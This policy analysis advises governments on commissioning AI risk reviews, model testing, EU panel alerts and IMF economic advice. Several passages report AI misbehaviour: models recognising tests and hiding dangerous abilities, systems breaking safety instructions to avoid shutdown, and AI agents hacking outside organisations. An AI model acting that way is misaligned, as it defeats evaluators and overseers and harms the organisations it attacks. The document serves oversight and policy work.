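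The tests are also losing their value. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem the Bletchley team also reported, and could then hide a dangerous ability from its examiners, either on someone's instructions or of its own accord. The Panel calls the difficulty "serious but not insurmountable" and lists several remedies, including tests that require a system to carry out real tasks, ways to inspect what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

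The Panel found no reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. It reports laboratory cases in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It cites a 2024 survey for this behaviour, which is old evidence for a claim about 2026 systems. The Bletchley team had judged in February that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Both statements can be true, because the UN Panel wrote mainly about missing safeguards, but a government that quotes only one will sound either too relaxed or too alarmed.

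The most specific security evidence concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. In a few weeks of testing, advanced models found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could also use this ability to find flaws. Much of this account relies on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla. The Panel had little alternative, but its reliance on them is an example of its own complaint that outsiders depend on what companies disclose.

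The Panel's conclusions about biological and chemical misuse were more cautious. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a would-be attacker needs, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

The evidence is firmer for harms that people already suffer. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them can encourage paranoid or suicidal thoughts. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. This finding deserves more attention, because a government in East Africa may learn very little about the product its citizens will use from a safety test in English.

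### How firm the findings are

The Panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It does not use a confidence scale for its findings, so readers have to judge from the wording and the references how well supported each one is.

The Panel is most open about uncertainty when it discusses economics. It presents cautious forecasts that AI will add under 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, alongside a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It explains that these differ in their assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. It also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the labour market, AI's environmental impact and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The safety chapters discuss uncertainty less and seldom note where experts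 disagree, although the Panel regards recording disagreements as part of its mandate.

The summary is sometimes less precise than the chapters. It mentions "documented deaths" linked to flattering chatbots, but a later chapter describes the link as an allegation made in court cases. It also states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent compared with 1940, and only for the United States. Neither discrepancy changes a major conclusion, but the chapters are safer for officials to quote.

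The Panel also makes one inference about jobs that goes further than its evidence. It contrasts the fall in employment among young Americans with Danish data that show almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may well be right, but the American figure covers workers aged 22 to 25 and the Panel gives no Danish figure for that age group, so institutions are only one possible explanation.

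Despite the ban on prescribing policy, the Panel made some mild recommendations. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and called a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". It also suggested that a UN-based platform would be a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to hold talks. This last recommendation is unwise because the United States already suspects the report of serving the UN's ambitions.

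### What the report leaves out

The Panel does not cover military AI or autonomous weapons because its mandate excludes them. It reads this limit broadly and also excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. Its warnings about deliberate misuse therefore tend to be about criminals, novices and other private actors. A state that wants to know what a hostile government might do with the same models has to ask its own defence and intelligence services.

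The Panel did not try to cover every risk and opportunity, and it does not rank those it covers. When representatives of Poland and Latvia asked in June which risks were the most acute or urgent, Bengio gave his personal view that governments underestimate how differently the technology could develop, and otherwise referred them to the report. A finance ministry with money for two safety programmes will not learn from the report which two to choose. The report also predates the Hugging Face breach, which the Panel discussed in its September brief.

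In less than four months, 40 experts collected existing research, agreed on the direction of the main trends and identified where evidence is missing. Their agreement has some value, since the members include nationals of China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. They did not have time for a systematic search of the literature across seven fields, or for outside specialists to check the result. Ressa said that members had roughly a month to debate the text. Governments can safely use the report as a shared starting point for discussion, but they should check the underlying studies before basing a law or a budget on any of its numbers.

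### The next edition

The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page on the UN website. The Panel will have about ten months from the publication of its first report. The United Nations has promised that the next one will be comprehensive.

The Panel is meant to publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible later work on courts, space and financial markets. The EU also asked for briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by non-state actors. The September brief on loss of control was not among the planned subjects. The Panel could produce it because the resolution lets its members choose the topics. A commissioner who wants an annual review to respond to events should copy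 that provision.

The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide earlier whether to continue the Panel, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may have only one full report to judge by then.

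## Commissioning model tests and expert advice for national or EU use

Neither Bengio's team nor the UN Panel tests AI models. Governments that want to know what a particular model can do, or want advice on using their own laws, have to arrange this separately. Some, including those of the UK, the United States and Japan, have set up permanent institutes. The EU's AI law provides for a panel of experts. The US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, to write a single study.

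| | Testing institute | Panel written into law | Contracted study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act Scientific Panel | Gladstone AI's 2024 report |
| Legal basis | A government decision | The AI Act and a Commission regulation | A contract |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Through the AI Office, which can demand it | None by right |
| What it publishes | Selected test results | Opinions, without confidential material | One report |
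| What follows a finding | The developer may fix the problem, and ministries may issue warnings | The AI Office decides whether to act | Nothing automatic |
| Best suited to | A government that needs technical results quickly and often | A regulator with legal powers and too few specialists | A ministry with one policy question |

### Testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and some of its staff also work on the secretariat of Bengio's report. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers, who share models with it before deployment, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

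Early access is valuable because the developer can still change the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute can also publish results quickly. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published tests of the model's cyber capabilities within six days. The British government then wrote to business leaders, but no British law required Anthropic to act on the results.

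The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The institute wrote in a letter that month, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

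Britain may yet give its testers legal backing. Narayan promised to legislate where necessary, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). By 24 October the government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In mid-November Britain's testers still had no such power. A new law would help less than it seems if the companies, their staff and their computers are all abroad, because a company could release a model late in Britain or not at all.

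The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and under that name it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. It has also tested open-weight models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so they are a sensible place for a small country to begin.

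Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 within the existing Information-technology Promotion Agency. Much of its early work was guidance for companies, including guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Writing guidance doesn't require access to unreleased models, but it doesn't give the government its own test results.

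A permanent institute suits a government that expects to ask technical questions every few months and can recruit people able to answer them. The UK has recruited such people despite paying less than the private sector. A government that needs only one answer, or that cannot get models from developers, should probably not start with an institute.

### Reading a test result

Officials can easily read too much into a good test, as the AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview shows. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that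 a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

It is tempting to tell a minister that the model became twice as good in a month. Ten attempts are too few to support that. Chance affects whether any one attempt succeeds, so a model that hasn't changed at all will score differently in different sets of ten. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a score. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, has these limits:

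(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Version | Attempts completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | about 11% to 60% |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | about 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so both versions could have had the same underlying success rate, such as 45 per cent. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant. But a direct comparison using Fisher's exact test also shows no significant difference, as two equally capable versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time.

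These runs alone therefore neither establish an improvement nor rule one out. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need over 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had not completed it. This makes a real improvement more likely, although the institute did not state how many attempts the earlier version had made.

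A government needs far less data if it only wants to know whether a model can do something at all. One complete run shows that it can, under the conditions of the test. Even a 30 per cent success rate is worrying if an attacker can try again.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and the test may overstate the danger to a well-run company. The institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and expected better results with a higher cap. The test may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

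Tests also become too easy. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, so the AI Security Institute could no longer measure the limit of its ability. The institute is now building harder simulations with active defences. A commissioner should ask for the summary that ministers read to include the number of attempts, the exact version of the model, the cap on computing and the confidence interval.

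### A panel written into law

The EU's Scientific Panel has a firmer legal basis than any of the institutes described above. The AI Act requires it, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets or other confidential material.

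Member states insisted on national quotas. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert prepared for developments in advanced AI. Zenner wanted the Commission to use an exception in the rules to choose specialists instead.

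The panel includes someone from every member state. The Commission's list shows that 49 of the 60 members are nationals of the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum. Members specialise in fields including the evaluation of AI capabilities, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. But the quotas left only 12 places for people from other countries, although most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

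National governments can also use the panel, which for a small member state is much easier than building an institute. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, can ask the AI Office for the panel's help with a case under the AI Act. If the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, the Commission assigns a rapporteur to lead the work, along with two contributors.

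### How a qualified alert works

The procedure for the panel's strongest power, the qualified alert, has seven steps.

1. **Suspicion.** Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, there are two possible grounds. A model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it may meet the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
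2. **Evidence.** If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a public-interest hearing with companies, researchers or others. To get a company's private documents, a rapporteur needs the consent of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must then persuade the AI Office to request them.
3. **Drafting.** The alert must contain a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, under *Article 90, EU AI Act*. Members can add anything else they consider relevant.
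4. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must approve the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
5. **Delivery.** The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
6. **Review.** The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.
7. **Decision.** The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

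An alert on the second ground can also lead the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack.

The two-week limit is the best feature of this procedure, since an adviser's warning can otherwise sit unread for months. The majority-vote requirement is more debatable, as it protects companies from a few alarmed experts but could delay a warning about a fast-moving incident. The AI Office has too much control over the evidence, because the panel can obtain a company's documents only through the office it is supposed to alert. The European Commission's rules require the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. A government that copies this procedure should require reasons in both cases and publish them where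 it can.

### From a warning to a test

The EU can go much further than the UK to get access to a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if a company's answers are inadequate or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board first, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement.

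The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's trained parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging of what the testers do, which matters because a company that knows the test questions could prepare its model for them.

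The Commission may appoint members of the Scientific Panel as testers without a further selection procedure. A company can object to a tester who lacks independence. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

It is disputed whether these powers cover a model that is still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic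 e OpenAI*. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised an analysis by a commentator named Farrell, who argues that the Act addresses systemic risks throughout a model's life, including early training, and so allows some oversight of a model that its developer plans to release in the EU.

If the official's reading prevails, the EU will have its strongest powers after an escape, when the harm may already have happened. The UK's voluntary agreements cover the period before release, when the EU would be unable to act under that reading. Farrell's recommendation to combine British technical skill with European legal power therefore makes sense. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also see a shortage of technical skill in the EU. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, they urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate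 AI independently of the companies and countries that develop it.

### The panel's meeting of 23 November 2026

The Scientific Panel's first in-person meeting was mostly for planning. The AI Office told members where it needed scientific help and invited them to propose subjects. Members spent the afternoon scoping their first five areas of work, from evaluations to loss of control. They will develop these with the AI Office over the coming months.

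At their special meeting on 9 October, members discussed recent losses of control, ways to monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help improve themselves.

The European Commission's account of the meeting did not mention a qualified alert. The panel had influenced the OpenAI and Anthropic cases less formally, by contributing questions. This was quicker than an alert, which would have added little because the AI Office was already investigating. Alerts will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the AI Office has missed or would rather not pursue. Almost six months after their appointment, the members were still deciding what to work on. A government that wants advice in a panel's first year should choose the first topics before appointing members.

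### A contracted study

Gladstone AI's report for the State Department is the best-known example of a government buying an AI risk study from a company. The department commissioned it in late 2022, and Gladstone published it in March 2024. Gladstone's researchers spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI developers. They warned that misuse of advanced AI, or loss of control over it, could be catastrophic, and proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train models.

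Gladstone's contract gave it no right to examine developers' models. Interviews can reveal worries that companies would not publish, and employees may speak more freely to a contractor than to a regulator. But interviews cannot show what a model does, and readers cannot easily check what anonymous employees say.

The report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the US government, and the department had no duty to adopt any of it. But news coverage called it government-commissioned, which made its proposals sound more official than they were.

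A contracted study can recommend policies, which Bengio's team and the UN Panel may not do, so it suits a ministry with a narrow question about its own options, such as which agency should handle AI incidents. It is a poor way to settle a scientific dispute, because one small team chooses the evidence and nobody has to review it. It can also take too long, as when OpenAI released GPT-4 while Gladstone was still at work. A ministry commissioning a study today should ask for an early draft within a few months, pay outside reviewers to criticise it, and decide in advance who will respond to the recommendations.

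### Testing together

Most governments lack the resources to test every important model, so their institutes have tried to share the work. Ten governments launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's practical work fairly well and omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

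The network's joint exercises have focused mainly on testing methods. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which every institute could run without negotiating access because anyone could download it. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it had been given.

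In early 2025, Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and compared human reviewers' marks with an AI model's. The tested models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI's marking both varied between languages. The testers also found that a literal translation could miss what made a request harmful in a particular culture. A government therefore needs people who know its languages to check a test, even if another country designed it.

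A third exercise, in mid-2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems of method rather than ranking the models, because an agent can take many routes through a task and a final score may hide an important mistake.

Governments need to agree on test methods before one can rely on another's results. The AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the length of task they can handle. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and reach very different conclusions because one allowed it more tokens.

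## Asking the IMF for the economic and financial part

The IMF can help finance ministries with questions that these reviews and test results may leave unanswered: how AI will affect their countries' tax revenue, banks and debt. It employs economists who already study AI, and it has regular access to officials and data in nearly every country.

### What a government can ask for

The IMF works through instruments much older than today's AI. According to The Nation's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026), it reviews each member annually, lends to countries in crisis, and trains officials. The loans have little to do with assessing AI, but the reviews and training can both cover the subject.

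| Service | How it works | What to ask about AI | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country review (Article IV) | IMF economists visit, question officials and write a report with policy advice | What AI may do to the country's jobs, tax revenue and debt | Usually every year |
| Global and regional reports | Staff analyse the world economy, the financial system or a region | How AI shocks could spread between countries | Regularly |
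| Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) | Specialists examine a country's banks, markets and supervisors | Whether they could withstand a cyberattack or a fall in AI shares | Every few years |
| Training and technical help | IMF staff and experts work with officials | How to supervise banks that use AI | On request |

The yearly review is the easiest place to start because Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, after which it is named, already requires it. A ministry that wants proper coverage of AI should raise the subject before the IMF's economists plan their visit. It should also bring a narrow question that they can calculate an answer to, such as how much income tax the country's call centres and software firms generate, because "How will AI affect us?" will get a general answer.

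A financial-sector assessment goes deeper than a yearly review but happens less often. The IMF is updating the programme to cover AI and cyber risks, according to UA.News' *IMF updates FSAP to account for AI risks*. Michaela Erbenova, a deputy director at the IMF, said the programme would check whether national authorities have the rules, standards and qualified specialists they need. Christina Papaconstantinou, deputy governor of the Bank of Greece, suggested following up the findings in the yearly reviews so authorities can adjust before the next full assessment. Governments should do this, since findings about AI go out of date within months.

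No single government can order a chapter in a global IMF report. It has to work through the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bankers who steer the Fund. According to the IMF, the committee meets twice a year, generally works by consensus without formal votes, and issues communiqués that guide the Fund's work for the next six months. A government that wants a global study of AI therefore needs other members to agree to a sentence in the communiqué requesting it.

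### Where the mandate stops

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) offers IMF members policy advice, training and, when necessary, financial support "within our core macroeconomic mandate". The IMF does not test AI models or review research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its work as of mid-November 2026, describes much the same role. IMF staff study AI's effects on economies, labour markets and financial stability, cover them in their surveillance and technical help, and bring countries together to compare policies. The overview also mentions harmonising regulations, but surveillance and meetings give the Fund no authority over AI developers.

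The same limit applies to AI accidents. Georgieva lists unsettling incidents involving frontier models among the events that could damage confidence and threaten financial stability, but finding out why a model misbehaved is a job for a testing institute.

### Readiness and exposed jobs

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores how ready countries are to adopt AI. It covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Georgieva uses it to show that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries". A ministry should look at its country's score in each area, because a good overall score can hide a serious gap in one of them. The index is a poor guide to safety, since a country can be well prepared to adopt AI models that are untested.

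The Fund's best-known estimate on AI is that roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, are exposed to it. A job is exposed if AI could do or help with a significant part of its tasks. In a rich country with 10 million workers, AI could therefore change about 6 million jobs. The government cannot work out from this estimate how many of those jobs will disappear.

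AI's effect on jobs and pay depends on which tasks it takes over. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF staff note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), gives two examples from research by Autor and Thompson. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, which was knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading tools take over the simpler part of a job and leave the harder part to people, so fewer people do the job but they earn more. A government that looks only at how exposed jobs are to AI could prepare for mass redundancies when its real problem will be low pay.

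The evidence so far is mixed. Georgieva writes that "there is no apparent impact on the job market", but she also cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand for workers fell by about 10 per cent in highly exposed occupations. Both can be true, because employers can hire less without dismissing anyone, and other occupations may grow. Still, her first statement is too reassuring for a minister whose country has many young job-seekers, especially since the UN Panel reported a relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs.

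### Working through the growth estimate

Georgieva estimates that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. The extra growth would accumulate. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 today and would grow by 3 per cent a year without AI and by 3.5 per cent with it.

| | Output without AI | Output with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 103.0 | 103.5 | 0.5% |
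| After 5 years | 115.9 | 118.8 | 2.5% |
| After 10 years | 134.4 | 141.1 | 5.0% |

The last figure comes from (1.035 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰, which is about 1.05. The starting growth rate hardly affects the result. An economy that would otherwise not grow at all would end up 5.1 per cent larger.

Timing matters much more. Georgieva warns that technological transformations "rarely happen overnight". If the extra growth began only in the sixth year, output after ten years would be about 2.5 per cent higher, half the headline gain. A treasury that had already spent the full amount would have to borrow the difference.

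Tax revenue could also grow more slowly than output. If a government collects 30 per cent of output in tax, 5 per cent more output should raise revenue by 1.5 per cent of what output would otherwise have been. But that assumes revenue rises in proportion to output. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base, and many countries rely heavily on taxing wages. The IMF can test this in an Article IV review, using the country's own tax figures.

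The IMF's estimate lies between the cautious forecasts and the full-automation scenario that the UN Panel compared. It is a reasonable basis for a budget, provided the budget also works with no AI boost. The estimate is also global, and at the October 2026 meetings Georgieva said that many lower-income countries outside the AI supply chain feared they were falling behind, according to The Straits Times' *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*.

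### The scenario exercise

The staff note by Barhoumi and colleagues grew out of a workshop that the IMF held on 10 and 11 December 2025 with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. On the first day, AI experts, academics and economists gave presentations. On the second, participants met privately to work through two possible five-year scenarios. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot tell who held which view.

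In the baseline future, regulation, infrastructure and the habits of organisations slow the adoption of AI, and it spreads unevenly. In the other, which the note calls "runaway diffusion", adoption accelerates across services and industry, and more workers lose their jobs early on. Productivity could rise substantially in both, with advanced economies better placed to benefit. Both could also strain public finances, as governments collect less tax from wages while more people need help. Social insurance that depends on having a job would become less effective.

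The most useful part for a heavily indebted government concerns interest rates. If investors come to expect very rapid growth from AI, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, may rise before the growth arrives. The effect on public debt follows from a standard approximation:

change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × d − s

Here r is the real interest rate, g is real growth, d is debt as a share of GDP, and s is the budget surplus before interest payments. If debt equals 100 per cent of GDP and r rises by one percentage point while g stays the same, the debt ratio rises by about one extra percentage point a year once the government has refinanced its old debt at the new rate. Over five years, this would add about five percentage points to the ratio, even if AI eventually delivered the expected growth. Barhoumi and colleagues found only limited evidence that markets expected such rapid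 growth soon, so this is a scenario to prepare for rather than a forecast.

The workshop also discussed AI that automates AI research, which worries many safety researchers. The note concludes that an "intelligence explosion" is not inevitable, because diminishing returns and the need to validate results could slow the process. A government could not learn from this finding about research and growth whether people could control the systems involved.

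Both of the exercise's futures assume that AI capabilities advance rapidly, but the International AI Safety Report treated a slowdown as plausible too. A ministry that borrows these scenarios should add a third in which AI disappoints. The note also does not necessarily represent the views of the IMF's management or Executive Board.

Barhoumi and colleagues recommend stronger tax and social spending systems, better tools for central banks and financial supervisors, and international coordination on standards and taxation. They acknowledge that a "critical gap" remains between the IMF's high-level analysis and practical, real-time guidance. An official who needs to know what to do next month should therefore ask for technical help as well as another study.

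### Borrowing and circular deals

The IMF's most immediate concern is how companies are paying for AI. Much of the investment comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres. According to Georgieva, their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years.

Many of the deals are also circular. A hyperscaler invests in an AI developer, which then buys data-centre capacity from it. If the hyperscaler invests $10 billion and the developer spends it all this way, the hyperscaler can report $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer's products then sell badly, the hyperscaler may lose both its investment and a major customer.

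Georgieva describes how this could become an international problem. Disappointing revenue lowers share prices, and the losses spread through companies that have borrowed heavily and depend on one another. Investors in other countries lose money too, because they own many of these assets. A small country with no AI industry could still be hurt through its banks or pension funds.

The bond figures show that investors have more at stake, but the figures can't be used to predict a crash, because profitable companies can carry a lot of debt. Georgieva advises using existing tools, including capital requirements, which make banks keep a cushion against losses, and concentration requirements, which limit how much they can risk on one borrower or group. She also wants a wider range of investors to help finance AI. A ministry can act on her first recommendation now by asking its supervisor which banks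 and funds have the most money in AI companies and their suppliers.

### Cyberattacks on banks

The IMF also treats AI as a threat to the financial system. It published an analysis of AI-driven cyberattacks in May 2026, and Georgieva returned to the subject in October. AI makes it faster to find and exploit software flaws, so defenders have less time to respond. An attack that stopped payments, trading or access to deposits would cause immediate losses. If it hit a system that many banks rely on, customers could lose confidence even in banks that were not attacked.

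Testing banks one at a time will miss some of this danger. Papaconstantinou pointed out that a well-defended bank is still vulnerable to attacks on the organisations or infrastructure connected to it. Georgieva recommends testing banks' resilience and having a system-wide plan to keep critical services running. For an FSAP, a government should list the payment operators, cloud companies and software suppliers that its banks share, and ask the IMF to consider what would happen if each one failed.

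The economists also need a realistic attack scenario. Results from a testing institute, such as those for Mythos Preview, can help them choose one, as long as they account for the lack of active defenders in the simulated networks.

### From Washington to Bangkok

AI was on the committee's agenda before the most alarming security tests appeared. Việt Báo's *IMF cảnh báo một loạt rủi ro cho kinh tế toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that in October 2025 the IMFC called for closer monitoring of systemic risks from AI, non-bank financial institutions and digital assets.

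The committee next met in Washington on 16 and 17 April 2026, just after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The IMF's text of the chair's statement mentions neither the model nor cyberattacks, and it hardly changed from October. Members promised to tackle financial risks by "strengthening surveillance of systemic risks stemming from artificial intelligence", and the two other subjects on the list were the same as before.

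The April statement gave the Fund no separate AI project either. Members' promise about systemic risks concerned their own conduct. They looked forward to two Fund reviews already under way, of its surveillance priorities and of the FSAP, but did not mention AI in connection with either. The FSAP review has since become a way for AI and cyber risks to enter the Fund's routine work.

AI had become a dominant topic by the annual meetings in Bangkok in October. Thailand, as host, also promoted the "Bangkok Blueprint", a framework against cyber-enabled fraud.

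### Safeguards and growth

On 16 October Georgieva appeared on a panel with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kurtenbach reports that she compared AI to a Formula 1 car that needs barriers around the track. She said the industry might give humanity its biggest gift, but "if the car runs over people, that gift may not be so ...".

She also said that society might not yet have the ethical foundation it needs for AI. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that she favoured a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments. She wanted industry to have a role because policymakers may struggle to keep up with the technology. Clark was less willing to rely on voluntary promises. According to the Financial Express, he said yes when asked whether he favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI, and called for "common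 sense standards".

Georgieva's argument is strongest where it draws on the Fund's own work. Banks can fail together, and a single bank has little reason to pay for the safety of the whole system, so the case for public rules is good. Her remarks about ethics may persuade ministers, but they go beyond what IMF economists can measure, so a government should not cite them as an IMF finding about the safety of AI models.

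The US Treasury emphasized the gains from AI more. Erin Browne, its undersecretary for international affairs, said Washington saw AI as a driver of productivity and growth and believed other countries looked to the United States for leadership on standards. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* likewise presented American work with the IMF and World Bank as support for a "pro-growth agenda".

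This emphasis is defensible because the Fund's own estimate implies large gains, and the lower-income countries that fear falling behind would not welcome a message only about danger. But an AI market crash or a successful attack on a payment system would damage growth. The two sides could have agreed to protect banks without settling how dangerous AI is in general.

### Agreeing on a name

The public dispute was over what to call the technology. The United States wanted the IMFC statement to use "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump had told government agencies to adopt the month before. Browne said the term described the technology better. Lars Klingbeil, Germany's finance minister, replied, "I will continue to call it artificial intelligence." Negotiators also considered "new technology", which would have avoided both terms.

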